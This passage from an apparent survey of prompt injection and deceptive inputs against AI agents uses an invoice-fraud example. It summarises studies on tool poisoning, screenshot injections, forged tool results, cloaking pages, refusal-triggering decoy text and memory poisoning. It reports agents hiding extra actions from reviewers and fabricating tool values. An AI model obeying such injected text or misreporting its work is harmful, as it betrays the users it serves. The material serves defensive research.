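Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026 to see which mechanisms attackers and researchers use. Removing exact duplicates left 444,498 attack instructions. They labelled 8,663 templates, which are attacks without the specific request. Thirteen benchmarks supplied 4,663 of these, and the other 4,000 were a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their attempts against its defences.

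A language model assigned the labels and quoted the words that justified each one. One author labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets agreed closely (an F1 score of 0.97 for the classes, where 1 is perfect agreement). Only one person did this check, so it doesn't measure how often two people would disagree.

| Mechanism | Benchmark templates | LLMail-Inject templates | AgentDojo templates | Disclosed incidents (of 13) |
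|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 100% | 13 |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% | 94% | 5 |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% | 8% | 1 |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% | 89% | 2 |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% | 0% | 2 |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% | 0% | 2 |

Most attacks combine several techniques from a few mechanisms. The median benchmark template used three techniques from two mechanisms. About 77% of the templates used only one or two mechanisms, and none used all six.

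Damianakis and Psounis also checked whether a computer would group the benchmark templates the same way without seeing the labels. They had a language model convert each template into a list of numbers representing how the attack is built, then grouped templates with similar numbers. Two templates from the same benchmark were put in the same group 98% of the time if they used the same techniques, and 39% of the time if they did not. Templates that used the same techniques but came from different benchmarks almost never shared a group. The grouping evidently depends on each benchmark's wording as well as on how the attacks are built.

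Most attempts fail. In LLMail-Inject and another competition, the SaTML CTF, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved the attacker's objective. This rate per attempt includes early drafts by people who later succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, a fraudster who sent a hundred different invoices would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a good defence may stop all hundred and attackers learn from their failures, but a low rate per attempt is still not very reassuring when attackers can easily make many attempts.

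The table also shows gaps in the benchmarks. AgentDojo, the benchmark with the bill containing a request for a second payment, has no templates with scenario framing or output coercion. InjecAgent and ASB, two other common agent benchmarks, use almost only instruction manipulation and structural spoofing. An agent could resist every attack in all three and still be vulnerable to the mechanisms they leave out.

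Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks include more obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion. The case is strongest for obfuscation, which the competitors used in 69% of their templates and the benchmarks in 5%. It is weaker for scenario framing, because the competitors, who faced live defences, used it less often than the benchmarks do. All three techniques were rare in the thirteen disclosed incidents, although thirteen cases are too few to settle the matter. None of the incidents combined more than three mechanisms, and in many of them the way the text reached the agent was decisive.

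### Text on a screen

*SnapGuard* (2026) describes agents that browse the web from screenshots. At each step, the model receives its instructions, a history of its actions and a picture of the current page. It describes the next action in words, such as clicking a particular button, and software carries it out on the page. The model also receives any words in the picture, so it may read the advertisement and small print that a person paying a bill online would ignore.

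An attacker can mislead an agent by controlling only part of a page. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of web agents, assumes that the attacker is a dishonest merchant or advertiser and places its attacks in ad slots and merchants' content blocks. Another paper named *MIRAGE* (2026) tests agents that operate mobile phones and puts the hostile text in content that app users can post. It covers five agents, ten apps and eleven attacker goals, and every agent was vulnerable. How realistic an altered screen looked did not predict whether the attack worked, so a filter that only checks for odd-looking screens can't reliably tell hostile screens from harmless ones.

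The mobile study did not run the agents on the same tasks without an attack, so some of the wrong taps it counts may be ordinary mistakes in reading the screen. It also assessed only the immediate action, so it can't show whether an agent would have corrected itself or gone on to do more harm.

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed a small visual patch, optimised for the attack, in what the agent saw. They traced its effect from the screenshot through the model's output to the command that the computer ran. In some of the successful attacks, the agent ran a malicious command in the terminal and then continued with the user's task. PIAtlas does not cover every attack of this kind, because it leaves out image patterns that contain no readable instruction.

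### Instructions in tool descriptions

A tool description states what a tool does and how to call it. *MCP-ITP* (2026) explains that, under the Model Context Protocol, descriptions enter the model's context when the harness registers a tool, before the agent calls any tool. A hostile description can therefore affect an agent that never calls that tool. Security researchers call this attack tool poisoning.

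Damianakis and Psounis give high authority to tool descriptions written by an agent's own developer, but not to those from MCP servers. The protocol's specification advises treating MCP descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But a model relies on both kinds in the same way, and it could not use MCP tools if it ignored all their descriptions.

According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, a hostile description can make the model choose the attacker's tool over a legitimate one, disregard safety guidelines, or fill in the details of a call wrongly. Suppose the invoice assistant connects to an outside currency converter whose description contains an instruction about payments. The assistant might follow that instruction when it calls the company's genuine payment tool, even if the converter always gives correct exchange rates.

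*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises the measurements of tool poisoning, which the security firm Invariant Labs named in 2025. The MCPTox benchmark then tested 20 agent setups on 1,348 malicious cases built from 353 real tools on 45 real servers. The setups generally failed, and the more capable models were often easier to exploit.

*MCP-ITP* reports that older injection methods lose most of their success when the attacker puts the text in a tool's description instead of in its results. This doesn't contradict MCPTox, whose cases were written for descriptions, whereas the older methods came from another channel. Together, the findings suggest that an attacker needs wording suited to the channel, and that a test which merely copies attacks from one channel to another will underestimate the risk.

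### Four kinds of failure

Once the model has accepted a hostile instruction, the agent may fail in several ways, whichever mechanism or channel the attacker used.

A *disclosure* gives information to someone who has no right to it. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in GitHub issues (problem reports), pull requests (proposed changes) and comments, and 19 were attempts to steal secrets such as access tokens. One targeted an agent that Google's Gemini CLI project uses to find duplicate issues. It contained instructions to copy a token to a place where a later step might publish it. In the chain from fault to failure, the misplaced token would be an error, and the disclosure would happen only if the later step ran.

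A disclosure can also begin without any hostile text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a weakness that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent waits for the user's click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that the click was real. Another browser extension could forge a click and make the agent read the user's email, documents and calendar. As in structural spoofing, this is an error about the source, but the program around the model makes it, not the model itself.

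An *unauthorised action* is one outside *A*, the set of actions the specification allows. Sixteen of the GitHub attacks tried to use an agent's privileges for the attacker's benefit without stealing anything. For example, one account posted the same bait in eleven of its own repositories, with instructions for any agent that took on the task to first follow the account and star all its projects, which would make them look popular.

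A *replaced goal* means the agent abandons the user's task for the attacker's. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected injections from websites and found that 99% were meant to override the model's current task, many by asking for random or meaningless output. Users will notice if they get random numbers instead of the summary they wanted.

The user is much less likely to notice a *hidden extra action*, where the agent completes the task and also does something else. Nakibly and Babo describe a small game whose owner has a coding agent build the features that players request. One player requested a new command. Hidden text in the request also asked for a million points each time someone used the command, and asked the agent to hide this during review. If the agent had complied, the command would have worked, and anyone who tested only the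 command would have approved it. Another example is the terminal command in *AgentHijack*, which the agent runs before doing the user's own task.

These failures overlap. A second payment to the fraudster is both an unauthorised action and a hidden extra one, and an agent with a replaced goal may disclose secrets while pursuing that goal. A test that checks only *G*, the outcome the user wanted, will detect the replaced goal but miss the hidden payment, as in the AgentDojo case.

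### How common injections are

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and articles about injections. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about ten injections per million addresses. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample. They found another 3,312 injections through two search engines for internet-connected machines, but they searched for injections directly, so these results don't help estimate how common injections are.

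Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were meant to extract secrets or system prompts. The most common purpose, with 8,894 injections, was to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce garbage. About 4,100 were meant to keep personal or copyrighted material out of AI systems, and 3,096 were meant to expose AI visitors, for instance by telling them to include a telltale word in a form. There were also 1,521 that promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. In the Common Crawl sample, website operators had written 80.6% of the injections themselves, so many of the injections are part of a dispute between those operators and the companies that scrape their sites.

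About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display. They also tend to last, since 65.8% of the affected pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of these texts by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models followed it most often, in 8.0% of their plain-text trials. Plain text removes the signs that a line was hidden. The rate for raw pages was 0.2%, but a quarter of those trials ended in an error because the page was too long for the model. In six trials, the model flagged the injection but still followed it.

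In MCPTox, by contrast, more capable models were often easier to exploit. One possible explanation is that stronger models recognise most web injections because they are crude commands, but follow hostile tool descriptions more faithfully because they resemble documentation. The tasks also differ, since the models in the web test had no tools to misuse.

Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute number, so the increase could be small in absolute terms. It found many pranks and attempts to promote businesses, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google expected the scale and sophistication of the attacks to grow. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect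 Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from people but an agent receives. They found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI systems, or 16 per million. Two thirds of these were projects' messages to their own agents, and 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items examined. Between June and September 2026, the rate of such text in new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million, but much of that growth came from projects' messages to their own agents.

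Their experience also shows that automated counts can be unreliable. A language model had labelled 1,019 of the items they reviewed as attacks, but only 32 were. Another 11 attacks were among items the model had labelled as something else. The web scan and the GitHub study probably miss attacks too, since one depends on known phrases and the other on hidden text.

The average rate understates the risk to prominent projects. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic, and 24 addressed a specific agent that the targeted project runs. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied how the project configured it. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked once the researchers removed hidden comments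 from the text.

That repair would not help the invoice assistant if the fraudster's line were visible. These scans also don't measure how often such invoices arrive, because they cover public websites and GitHub, and the fraudster sent his invoice by email.

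## Inputs that mislead or stop an agent without giving orders

If the fraudster changes only the account number, the invoice contains no instruction to detect or disobey. The assistant's reasoning might run as follows:

1. The manager wants each approved invoice paid to the supplier who issued it.
2. A manager approved this invoice.
3. The supplier's account is the one on the invoice.
4. So the approved amount should go to that account.

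The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise is false, so the argument is valid but unsound. A more capable model would draw the same conclusion from the same premises, so better logic alone won't prevent the payment. The assistant has to check the third premise against a source the fraudster can't write to.

### Why detectors of instructions miss false claims

Some harnesses pass incoming text through a classifier that looks for injected instructions. These classifiers can fail even when the text contains one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that the classifier PIGuard caught nearly every injection on one benchmark but let through almost every injected tool output in an agent setting when its threshold was set to keep false alarms at 1%. The altered invoice contains no injected instruction for a classifier to detect, and its false account number looks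 like any other account number.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether the head really did. To test classifiers on such claims, they generated 4,200 pairs of emails to an assistant that can send replies. The emails in each pair differ only in one clause, which in one email claims that the assistant already has authority to act and in the other makes no such claim.

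Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, scored between 0.43 and 0.59 AUROC at telling the two kinds apart. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The test design partly explains these scores, because the user's request is what makes the claim false, and the classifiers never saw it. But any filter that reads only the incoming message also lacks that information.

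The pairs also help separate the effect of deception from failures that would have happened anyway. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral emails. The false claim added about four percentage points, and the rest was the model's ordinary failure to respect the limits of its task.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, informally, that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking legitimate requests. Any false claim that an attacker could use to justify an action will be true on other occasions. Suppliers do change banks, so a rule that rejects every new account number will also hold up some genuine payments. The argument assumes that the agent has no evidence of whether the claim is true when it decides. A company can get that evidence by phoning the supplier,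 but this takes time and reduces the benefit of using an agent.

### False documents and slanted evidence

A deep research agent searches for sources, collects evidence and writes a report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how easily false documents mislead such agents. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion, generated documents that supported it, and put them where the agent's searches would find them. The documents contained no instructions. The main experiments covered two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models.

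None of the reports endorsed the chosen false conclusion without the false documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one such document. The comparison shows that the agents would not have reached these conclusions anyway. They may have made other mistakes, because the study counted only the one false conclusion for each task.

The models could recognise the documents as false. Before the experiment, five models with web search checked every document, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that all five classified as misleading. The five included all three models that later ran the agents. A model that rejects a document when asked to verify it may therefore still rely on it when asked to write a report. Similarly, the invoice assistant might be able to explain the risks of unfamiliar bank details but still pay into the account because nobody asked about them.

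The agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of cases when the documents looked like research papers, and in 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Attributing the documents to a less authoritative institution reduced the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. Changing their rank in the search results or adding more of them made little difference. Timing had the largest effect. The rate was 40.5% when the false documents were present from the start, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later research gives an agent a chance to displace false evidence, although false content can also accumulate over a long session.

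Evidence can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Suppose the manager asks the assistant which of two suppliers to keep, and one of them sends a folder documenting all of its rival's late deliveries and none of its own. The assistant could summarise the folder accurately and still recommend the wrong supplier. An appeal to consequences can also slant a decision. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting and might leave. The email is an attack if that claim is false, but otherwise confirming helps the user.

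*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested a case close to the supplier's folder. In one part of its benchmark, ToxicBench, a search returned relevant-looking material that favoured a wrong answer. Across nine combinations of model and agent framework, the agents answered correctly in 69% of runs on average. In 22% of the runs where the slanted material reached them, they adopted the wrong answer without checking it or noticing a problem. That answer contradicted the source data, so the results are weaker evidence of how agents handle a selection of true facts on a question of judgement.

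### Forged tool results

Most of ToxicBench concerns false results from tools. The agent answers questions about small data tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. The tool finds the right answer, but a program between the tool and the agent changes the result, for example by attaching the amount to a different store. The changed result arrives in the usual format, without an error message. The table stays correct, so an agent that rereads the rows can discover the mistake.

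Tao and Yin ran each task with and without the alteration, keeping the model, question and data the same. In 118 tasks with a GPT model and three agent frameworks, the agents succeeded in 92% to 99% of the runs without it. The alterations lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. In some runs, the agent didn't call the relevant tool and so never received an altered result, which means the drop understates the effect of a false result that reaches the agent.

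Agents also report false values when nobody has deceived them. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools had failed stated values the tools had never returned in 10.2% of cases under a neutral prompt and 14.1% under a prompt written for deployment. This happened mostly when the tool reported success but returned nothing usable. When the tool reported an error, the rate was between zero and 1.2%. An investigator who finds a wrong account number in a payment should therefore check whether it appears in the tool results. If it does, the agent relied on false evidence. If it appears in nothing the agent read, the agent probably invented it and there is no fraudster to find.

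Telling the agent to check its answer works only if the check brings in better evidence. Tao and Yin also ran tests in which the program could alter later results as well as the first one. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent obtained fresh evidence and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check had returned altered data. A smaller experiment controlled what the agent could see on its second attempt. With clean evidence, agents that started again were right 48 times out of 48, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right 47 times. When the relevant values remained false, neither group was right in any of its 48 attempts. Likewise, the invoice assistant would find the same account number each time it reread the altered invoice, so it needs to compare that number with the finance department's list or last month's invoice.

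An attacker who can't tamper with a tool may be able to imitate its output in text, as in the disguised emails that Choi and colleagues studied. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes a fictional AI travel agent that books a flight only after a successful payment. Amit concludes that the booking system must confirm the payment itself, because a forged payment result would satisfy the agent's rule.

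### Pages that only agents see

A person can check an agent's evidence by opening the web page it cited, but only if the site shows them both the same page. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) explains how a dishonest site can show the agent a different one. Browsing agents often have recognisable fingerprints, such as traces of automation software, a network address in a data centre, or unusually regular behaviour. The site can use these to identify an agent and give it a different page, a technique called cloaking that website owners have long used on search engines. *FP-Agent* (2026) measured the fingerprints of seven browsing agents to give website operators finer control over automated visitors.

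Zychlinski built an internal website with technical documentation and a second version for agents, which required a secret from the user's computer before showing the documentation. He tried the attack on the coding tool Cursor with three models, and it succeeded with all of them. This small demonstration used a single site, and the agents' version contained a request, so it tests serving agents a separate version more than the effect of false facts.

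False facts would be harder to notice. Suppose the assistant checks the altered invoice against a web page that seems to belong to the supplier but that the fraudster controls. The page could show the assistant the fraudster's account number and show a clerk the genuine one. The clerk would find nothing wrong and might blame the assistant for misreading the page. To investigate, the company would need a saved copy of the page as the assistant received it.

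### Acting on information the model distrusts

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their own warnings, using 196 false notices about payments, passwords and logistics, such as a changed schedule or location. Each had a genuine counterpart from the same fictional organisation. Five models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received simulated tools and a user's request to act on the notice.

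When a model had rated a notice's credibility 3 or lower, it still carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Gemini-3.6-Flash had the lowest rate, and the other four models were smaller and openly available. When Kanaan and colleagues omitted the question about credibility, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points. Asking for a rating therefore makes a model more careful, so a test that always includes the question will make agents look safer than they are in ordinary use.

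These rates measure more than deception, because the user had asked for the action and a model might comply despite its doubts. When the user instead forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion. The user's wording evidently affects an agent's behaviour at least as much as the agent's opinion of the notice does.

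Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every false notice about payments or passwords but acted on 48% of those about logistics, even though it rated the logistics notices only 1.7 for credibility on average. Unlike the payment notices, the altered invoice doesn't resemble a familiar scam, because it comes from a known supplier for work the company ordered. It is closer to a logistics notice, which looks routine and which the model can't verify from what it has been given. Gemini's refusal of the false payment notices is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to pay the invoice.

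A short warning about misinformation reduced Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of genuine requests that Gemini completed from 89% to 48%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict this kind of loss when a defender becomes more suspicious without getting better evidence.

### When the right action depends on outside content

An agent could avoid false evidence by ignoring outside content, but then it couldn't pay an invoice. The manager's request doesn't include the suppliers' names, the amounts or the account numbers. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, call such tasks context-dependent, and write the correct next action as

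*a*ₜ = π(*q*, *C*ₜ)

where *q* is the user's request, *C*ₜ is what the agent has read up to step *t*, and π is the agent's way of choosing an action. The attacker adds text to an item in *C*ₜ that the agent needs for its decision, and succeeds if the agent then does something that is not equivalent to *a*ₜ for the purposes of the task. If the user says "do what Alice asked in her email", the email even decides what kind of action the agent should take. A safeguard that treats the email purely as data leaves the agent with nothing to do.

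Weng and colleagues built AgentLure, a benchmark of such tasks. It has ten tasks in each of four simulated settings (banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack) and eight kinds of attack on each task, for 320 cases in total. The attacks arrive through tool descriptions, tool results, retrieved documents, memory, installed skills and messages from other agents. Four experienced users of agents wrote the cases, and two of the paper's authors checked them and sent 23 back for revision. The last column of the table gives a version of each attack for the invoice assistant.

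| Attack in AgentLure | What it tries to change | Possible result for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Which tool the agent chooses | It pays by a method that the bank can't reverse |
| Argument | A value in an otherwise proper tool call | It pays the fraudster's account |
| Condition | What the agent believes has happened | It believes the supplier has closed its old account |
| Reasoning | The evidence or criteria for a choice | It treats the newest bank details as the most reliable |
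| Memory | What the agent stores for later tasks | It uses the false details again next month |
| Handoff | What one agent passes to another | It receives the false details as already confirmed |
| Skill | A set of instructions the agent has installed | It follows a payment guide with one harmful step |
| Workflow | The steps of a longer procedure | It pays first and asks for confirmation afterwards |

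Without a safeguard, an agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 92.5% of the tasks when it was not attacked and 38.4% when it was. The attacker succeeded in 28.8% of the attacked cases overall, and in 55.0% for the most successful of the eight attack types. These figures are weak evidence about the strongest current agents, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. They also don't isolate the effect of false evidence, because some of AgentLure's attacks contain instructions. In the paper's example, an electricity bill contains a hidden request for a second payment, described as a service charge.

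Telling the agent to treat outside content as data and ignore any instructions in it didn't help. The attack success rate was 33.1%, slightly higher than without this advice. Another safeguard, which allowed only the tools the user's request seemed to need, lowered the rate to 8.8% but also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack to 65.0%. ARGUS, the safeguard the paper proposes, instead checks whether trustworthy evidence supports each action.

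The attack success rate also leaves out cases where an attack stops the agent from completing the user's task but doesn't achieve the attacker's goal. The agent failed the user's task in 61.6% of the attacked cases, while the attacker succeeded in only 28.8%, so in at least 32.8% of cases neither the user nor the attacker got what they wanted. Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to explain all of these failures, since the agent failed only 7.5% of the tasks without an attack.

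### Inputs that make an agent stop

Avizienis and colleagues define availability as readiness for correct service. An input that makes an agent stop, refuse its task or use up its budget is an attack on the agent's availability. The fraudster gains no money from such an attack, but preventing a company from paying its suppliers might be enough for a competitor or an extortionist.

In the specification's terms, the agent fails to reach *G*, the outcome the user wanted, or exhausts *B*, its budget. For example, a supplier's website might answer every request for an invoice with a link to another page, until the assistant has used all 500 of its tool calls. Precautions can have the same effect. If the company's rules tell the assistant to hold any invoice with unfamiliar bank details, an attacker could stop the month's payments by sending copies of every supplier's invoice with the bank details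 changed. The assistant would be following the rules each time it held one. Checks also take time. In Tao and Yin's tests, an agent that made a second, carefully instructed attempt took 39.8 seconds on average, compared with 16.9 for a single attempt. The company therefore needs a deadline for resolving held invoices and enough clerks to meet it.

Text on a forbidden subject can also stop an agent without telling it to, because safety training can make the model refuse to continue with a harmless task. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports that the security firm Socket found malicious software packages containing text meant to trigger refusals in the AI tools that inspect them.

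Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for detecting intruders, used the method against attackers. It built a cloud computing account with about 300 resources and enough deliberate security flaws to create ten attack paths. It gave agents running five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese models DeepSeek 4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6) limited access and told them to do as much as they could without destroying anything. In some runs, the account also contained a decoy secret with a short text designed to trigger the model's safety refusals or its provider's filters.

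Tracebit scored 152 runs. The agents completed at least one attack path in 91% of runs in the clean account and 15% of runs with the planted text. The share of runs in which they gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%, and for Opus 4.8 it fell from 93% to zero. Each refusal is a successful defence for the account's owner, although it is a failure of availability for the attacker.

The effect is large, but it was measured on carefully selected texts. Tracebit discarded most of its candidates, because a text that triggers a refusal in a short prompt usually fails once an agent has tens of thousands of other tokens in its context. Many of the texts also borrowed techniques from prompt injection, such as urgent notes addressed to the agent, so forbidden subjects may not account for the whole effect. The clean account contained no decoy, so finding a decoy may itself have made some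 agents more cautious. Such caution may not explain much of the effect, though. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), Tracebit's announcement of the study, reports that in an earlier test with ordinary decoys, the strongest models still took a critical action within 14 minutes on average.

Tracebit has a commercial interest in the result and now offers the planted texts as an option in its product. It did not test OpenAI's models. It also did not test models stripped of their safety training, which an attacker could switch to. The test doesn't show how often such a text would stop the invoice assistant, because Tracebit's agents were breaking into an account, and a model may refuse more readily during an attack than while paying bills. If the text did work on an invoice, it might block more than one payment, because the assistant could keep refusing to pay other suppliers' invoices as long as the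 text stayed in its context.

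## Following an error through one agent's run

A hostile text can affect the invoice assistant for as long as it stays in the context, but the error it causes can last much longer, because the assistant may save the error in its notes.

### From the March invoice to the April payment

The false account number could reach April's payment in five steps:

1. In March, the harness opens the attachment and the altered invoice enters the context.
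2. The model writes a plan that gives the fraudster's account as the supplier's.
3. The context grows too long, so the harness replaces it with a summary. The summary contains the line "Supplier's bank details: account X" and doesn't mention the invoice.
4. After paying, the assistant copies that line into its notes for later months.
5. In April, the harness loads the notes into a new context, and the assistant pays a genuine invoice into account X.

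The third step removes the detail most likely to make someone suspicious. Wang and colleagues warn that a summary can silently turn "not checked" into "verified". They propose that an agent's memory should record each fact's source and version, when the agent observed it, how certain it is, and which conclusions depend on it. If the company learned the invoice was forged, it could use these records to withdraw the plan, the summary and the note together.

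Text can also gain authority after an agent stores it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two autonomous agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Hermes copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. A line from an email, which had no authority when it arrived, can therefore return in the system prompt, the channel with the most authority. Hermes was much more vulnerable than OpenClaw to every class of attack tested. It also saves information more freely, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the system prompt.

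The harm a lasting error does depends on how often the agent corrects itself. Wang and colleagues illustrate this by treating a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*, and a contaminated run recovers with probability *r* or fails with probability *b*. If *q* = 0.03, *b* = 0.05 and the agent never recovers, it has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without failing. Raising *r* from zero to 0.25 increases that chance to about 60%, while halving *q* and leaving *r* at zero increases it from 10% to only about 31%.

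These probabilities are invented, and an attacker can choose when to attack. In a real run, one error may also make later errors more likely. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed but inserted wrong answers into the record of the models' earlier work. The models then did worse on later steps.

### Contamination within a session

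An attacker can also spread a deception over several inputs. The fraudster might first send an email saying that the supplier is changing banks, then another thanking the company for updating its records, and finally the invoice. Each message looks ordinary, but together they make the new account number seem expected.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) calls this session context contamination. An attacker introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning, without triggering a safety control at any single step. Over twelve months of tests, Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, found the method highly effective and hard to detect. Detecting it requires analysing behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems could not do. Microsoft's announcement gives no success rates.

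*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026) measured how models respond to a false premise from an earlier turn. The study presented the same premise in five ways, including an explicit order to override the model's instructions. The three models tested behaved differently from one another, and GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted the premise in its 500 sessions.

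That is a good result for one model, but the sessions covered only ten cases. They also ran at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's replies vary little, so they provide less information than 500 independent sessions would. The cases came from five fields of knowledge, where a model may be able to check a premise against what it learned in training, but it learned nothing in training about a particular supplier's bank account.

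### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in what an agent stores and later recalls. According to Microsoft, an attacker needs only one successful injection, because the agent then carries the content into later sessions itself.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides a memory-poisoning attack into writing, retrieval and use. The attack succeeds only if the memory keeps some of the attacker's content, a later query retrieves it, and the agent changes its behaviour as a result. Many memory systems summarise or rewrite what they save, so an investigator who searches the memory for the exact text of a hostile email may find nothing, even if it contains the attacker's content.

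*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured these stages in five memory systems. It joined tasks from AgentDojo into runs of up to 60 sessions. Each session began with a new context containing the user's request and whatever the memory system retrieved. At the end, the memory system processed the session and saved its own version. The attacker added one hostile instruction to one tool result in the first session and did nothing afterwards. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Luna in runs that stayed within one setting, such as banking.

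| Memory system | What it keeps | Runs in which it stored the instruction | Later tasks in which it retrieved the instruction | Later tasks in which the agent followed it | Runs in which the agent followed it at least once later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | A hierarchy of memories | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
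| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Four of the systems almost always stored the instruction in some form. Mem0 stored it less often, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts and discards the rest. The systems differed more in what they retrieved. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned only facts about relations, and the instruction was not among them. When the instruction was retrieved, the agent followed it only about a quarter of the time with four of the systems and 14% of the time with Mem0.

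Those rates are for instructions not adapted to the memory system. When a second model used feedback from trial runs to revise the instruction for each system, the agent followed it in 46% of later tasks with Letta and 44% with A-MEM. With Graphiti, the rate rose only to 9%.

A fuller memory made the attack less effective. In runs that mixed several settings, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. The agent then followed the instruction in 5.3% of later tasks with Memora, the highest rate of any system tested, and in none with Letta. But a low rate per task can still affect many users, because the agent with Memora followed the instruction at least once in 45% of runs.

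Deleting the first poisoned entry may not end the attack. When an agent follows a stored instruction, the memory system saves that session too, and the new entry may contain the instruction. With the revised instructions, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned content retrieved at least one of these later entries. If the invoice assistant saves a record of March's payment to account X, the record will look like a precedent in April. A check that compares each account number with the one the company paid last month would also accept account X.

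Two other studies found that rewriting content before saving it offers some protection. The attack in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) got its content into memory in 98% of attempts on average. The only agents below 100% were Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform content before saving it. The stored content took effect about 60% of the time, far more often than in MemoryDojo. One likely reason is that this study used a query meant to trigger the planted memory, while Yang and colleagues' agents went on to their next tasks.

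*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without safeguards and found corruption rates of 55% to 67%, even though the agents were more than 91% accurate without poisoning. Memory that kept records intact was the most vulnerable, and memory that split content into facts was the least vulnerable. Content that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than content from the user.

Rewriting might protect the invoice assistant less. MemoryDojo's attacker planted instructions, and a system that extracts facts may discard an instruction but keep a supplier's account number, which is the kind of fact it should save. False facts can also displace true ones in retrieval. This happened in a synthetic test in *ConsistencyGate* (2026) with no checks on what the agent stored. Half the stored facts stayed wrong over 100 turns, and the agent's question-answering score levelled off at 0.45, where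 1 is perfect.

Flawed memories can change an agent's behaviour even when most of its memories are sound. *Memory Contagion* (2026) studied memories that carried an evaluator's bias, such as a preference for longer answers, and detected a change in behaviour when only 20% of the memories were biased. The study involved no attacker, so it is only indirect evidence about poisoning.

### Tracing a failure backwards

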